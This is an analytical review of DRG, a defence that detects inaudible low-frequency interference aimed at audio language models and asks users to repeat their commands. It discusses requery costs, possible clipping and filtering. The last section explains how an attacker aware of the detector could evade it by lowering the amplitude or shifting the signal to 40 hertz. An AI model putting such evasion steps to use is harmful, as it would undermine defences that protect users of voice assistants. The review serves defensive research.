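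Some systems for ordinary recognition errors already choose what to ask the user based on the cause of the error. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to judge whether a recogniser failed because the sound was damaged or because the words were unfamiliar. Their system asks the user to repeat the words or find a quieter place if the sound was damaged, and to explain or spell the words if they were unfamiliar. A recogniser that doesn't know a name will probably get it wrong again if the user only repeats it. This approach lowered the word error rate by up to 31% with simulated users.

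Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried second recordings against four other kinds of added sound, including random noise and Carlini and Wagner's attack. A clean second recording gave the best result, or tied for it, in 19 of 24 cases. This supports requery in general more than it supports DRG, because any attack that affects only the first recording leaves the second one clean. The researchers also assumed that the user would be asked to repeat. Nearly 99% or more of the energy in these other sounds lies above 20 hertz, so a detector trained to find energy below 20 hertz would probably not have triggered the request.

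These experiments used existing benchmark recordings, so nobody actually repeated a request. People change how they speak after a machine mishears them. *Corrections in spoken dialogue systems* (Swerts, Litman and Hirschberg, 2000) found that the TOOT dialogue system misrecognised users' corrections more often than their other utterances. The corrections differed in rhythm and pitch, in ways consistent with exaggerated pronunciation. Modern recognisers should cope better, but a real second attempt may still be less useful than a clean copy of the first.

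A user can repeat a command, but some recordings capture sounds that can't be repeated, such as a passing siren or last week's meeting. MMAU itself contains environmental sounds and music, for which asking the speaker to repeat makes little sense.

### The cost of being asked again

Detection takes little compute because it needs only a frequency analysis of the recording and two distance calculations, without a neural network or a query to the audio language model. Most of the extra time and computation comes when the detector raises an alarm. For a four-second command, the user has to listen to the request and then speak for another four seconds, and the model has to process twice as much sound plus the extra instruction.

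The longer query can also make the answer worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by forcing a requery on every clean recording. The MMAU scores here appear to cover its 100 speech questions:

| Test | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | StepAudio2 Mini | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, accuracy | 72% → 69% | 66% → 69% | 75% → 62% |
| RAVDESS, accuracy | 18% → 21% | 75% → 74% | 29% → 25% |
| LibriSpeech, word error rate | 3.5% → 3.7% | 3.0% → 3.1% | 3.2% → 3.7% |

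Most changes are too small to interpret, because three percentage points are only three recordings. Qwen3-Omni's 13-point loss on MMAU is harder to dismiss. In normal use, the loss would affect only clean recordings that trigger a false alarm, so average accuracy would fall by about 0.1 points at one false alarm per 100 clean recordings and by about 0.9 points at seven per 100.

Comparing recordings is a known weakness of these models. In *MUGEN*, Yang, Tsai and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose which of five recordings fitted a description. The best open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, was right 28.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Gemini 3 Pro was right 69.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni reached 70% when the choice depended on what people said rather than on qualities such as voice or timing. For commands, DRG mostly needs models to compare what was said, but for emotion recognition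 it needs them to compare those other qualities.

People also tire of repeating themselves. In *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding*, Kim, Wang and colleagues at Amazon Alexa (2021) warned that asking a question at every ambiguity would hamper the user experience, and trained a model to ask only when the answer was likely to matter. DRG, by contrast, asks again whether or not the model could have answered correctly from the first recording.

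Asking for only the damaged words would save some effort. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, built a system that finds the words a recogniser has probably misheard and asks what the speaker said between the words on either side. They measure the burden on the speaker as

interruptions per minute + 0.05 × repeated words per minute

On recordings of meetings made with distant microphones, the system removed 16% of word errors at a burden of 6, using replies recorded by a microphone close to the speaker. That burden could mean five interruptions a minute, each asking for four words. With synthetic speech as the reply, the system removed 23% of errors, probably because the real recordings included hesitations and other people's voices. So even a well-targeted request places a noticeable burden on the user, and its benefit depends on the quality of the reply.

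Parashar and colleagues also warn that a recogniser may interrupt people with less common accents more often, because it makes more mistakes on their speech. DRG's detector doesn't recognise words, so accent should matter less. Its false alarms would more likely affect people with a noisy microphone or a room with low-frequency rumble, and they might have to repeat every command.

An attacker could also exploit this by keeping the interference running, which would make the assistant ask the user to repeat themselves each time, even if the defence then recovered the right answer.

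### Whether the interference clipped the speech

The experiments leave an important doubt about why the attack works. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave each added sound a root-mean-square amplitude of 4 but did not state the scale. If they used the usual scale, which has a maximum of 1, the interference was 80 times as strong as speech with an average amplitude of 0.05, or 38 decibels louder, and too large for an ordinary audio file to hold.

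Audio software usually clips such values, which means reducing them to the limit. Rullgård (2020), in *Prevent SoX from doing the clipping?*, quotes an exchange in which the audio program SoX clipped over a million samples of a file whose values ran from −5 to 5. A researcher could clip a recording by accident, because python-soundfile's *Source code for soundfile* sets the default for WAV files to 16-bit audio, which can't hold values beyond full scale.

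Clipping at this level would destroy most of the speech. A steady tone with a root-mean-square amplitude of 4 has a peak of 5.7 and stays between −1 and 1 only 11% of the time. If the tone were at 10 hertz, about 6 milliseconds of speech would survive 20 times a second. The model would then fail because it had hardly any speech to work with, regardless of how sensitive it was to low frequencies.

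The filtering results are consistent with clipping. Speech has little energy below about 80 hertz, so if the interference were simply added to the speech, a good filter could remove it and leave the speech nearly untouched. Accuracy should then return almost to 53.6%, but directly suppressing low frequencies did worse than DRG's 46.1%. Clipping would explain this, because no filter can restore speech that is already lost. So would a filter that was too weak or that also removed part of the speech.

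Two general noise-removal methods also did worse than DRG. This is less surprising, because *SEE* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study with the same lead author, found that conventional noise removal helped audio language models only marginally and sometimes made their answers worse.

Other results count against clipping. Listeners heard the same mixed recordings as the models and barely noticed the interference, but they would almost certainly have noticed speech chopped into tiny slices. The researchers also scaled Carlini and Wagner's perturbation to the same amplitude. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 67% of MMAU's speech questions correctly with it, against 69% with nothing added, and listeners gave the perturbation an average rating of only 3.75. A perturbation 38 decibels louder than the speech would have drowned it out. So either the amplitude of 4 is on some other scale, or the researchers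 did not apply it to every sound as described. Repeating the test with all values kept below 1 would show whether the low frequencies themselves cause the damage.

### Why ordinary noise did as much harm

Ordinary noise with the same energy lowered accuracy about as much as the low-frequency signal. These are averages over the six models, calculated from the published scores:

| Added sound | MMAU | RAVDESS |
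|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 36.3% |
| Low-frequency interference | 57.6% | 7.7% |
| Random noise | 58.8% | 10.7% |
| Recorded everyday noise | 58.9% | 9.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 67.4% | 16.3% |
| Universal attack on Whisper | 68.9% | 28.5% |

In the researchers' own statistical tests on MMAU, the low-frequency signal did not differ significantly from either random or everyday noise, probably because all three brought the models close to the score they would get without useful audio. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models MMAU's written questions with no sound. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 48.7% correctly and Qwen3-Omni 56.6%. Some questions give the answer away, such as one that asks for the source of a "moo" sound.

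Under the low-frequency interference, the same two models scored 61.3% and 59.3% on a smaller sample of MMAU. Qwen3-Omni was therefore close to its score without audio, but Qwen2.5-Omni must still have been using some of the sound. On RAVDESS, guessing among eight emotions would give 12.5%, and the average for each of the three sounds was below that. Once a model is guessing, a stronger attack can't lower its score much further, so we can learn little from these comparisons about which sound is more disruptive.

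A useless sound may also do harm. *When Silence Matters* (2025) found that adding irrelevant audio to written reasoning problems lowered models' accuracy, even when the audio was silence. Louder and longer sounds lowered accuracy more.

The low-frequency signal is therefore unusual mainly because people don't notice it. A user who hears loud noise will probably repeat the request without being asked, or move somewhere quieter. DRG is most useful when the user hears nothing wrong.

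### Real microphones and attackers who know the guard

Zhang, Wang and colleagues mixed the interference into the recordings digitally rather than playing it through the air. They cite measurements showing that special rotary loudspeakers can produce these frequencies and that phone microphones can record them. But phone microphones weaken such low sounds considerably, and an ordinary laptop or phone loudspeaker may not produce them loudly enough.

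Many voice products also filter out low frequencies before any model receives the sound. The high-pass filter in WebRTC, open software for voice and video calls, has a cutoff of 90 hertz and weakens frequencies well below it by 80 decibels. That would reduce an amplitude of 4 to 0.0004, about 42 decibels below typical speech, as long as nothing had clipped the recording first. 3GPP's *High-pass Filtering*, part of the specification for a phone codec, describes a weaker filter, with a cutoff of 20 hertz, that reduces a 10-hertz tone by only about 12 decibels. A 10-hertz tone with an amplitude of 4 would still be 26 decibels louder than the speech after this filter.

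The evaluation did not include an attacker who knew about DRG. Such an attacker could make the signal quieter until DRG classified the recording as clean. That would probably weaken the attack, since accuracy fell steeply as the amplitude rose to 4 and then levelled off.

Changing the frequency may be a better way to evade the detector, because the detector treats neighbouring frequencies as unrelated. Suppose the interference centre has 90% of its sound at 10 hertz, and an attacker sends a recording with 90% at 40 hertz. The squared distance to the interference centre is about 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. The clean centre's sound is spread thinly over many frequencies, so the squared distance to it is about 0.9² = 0.81. DRG would classify the recording as clean, even though almost all of its sound is a low hum.

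No one has tested whether a 40-hertz signal would disrupt the models as much, and people would hear it if it were loud enough. A detector that added up all the sound below 80 hertz would catch it, and a filter like WebRTC's would remove most of it. The attacker would then have to use higher frequencies, which people hear much more easily.
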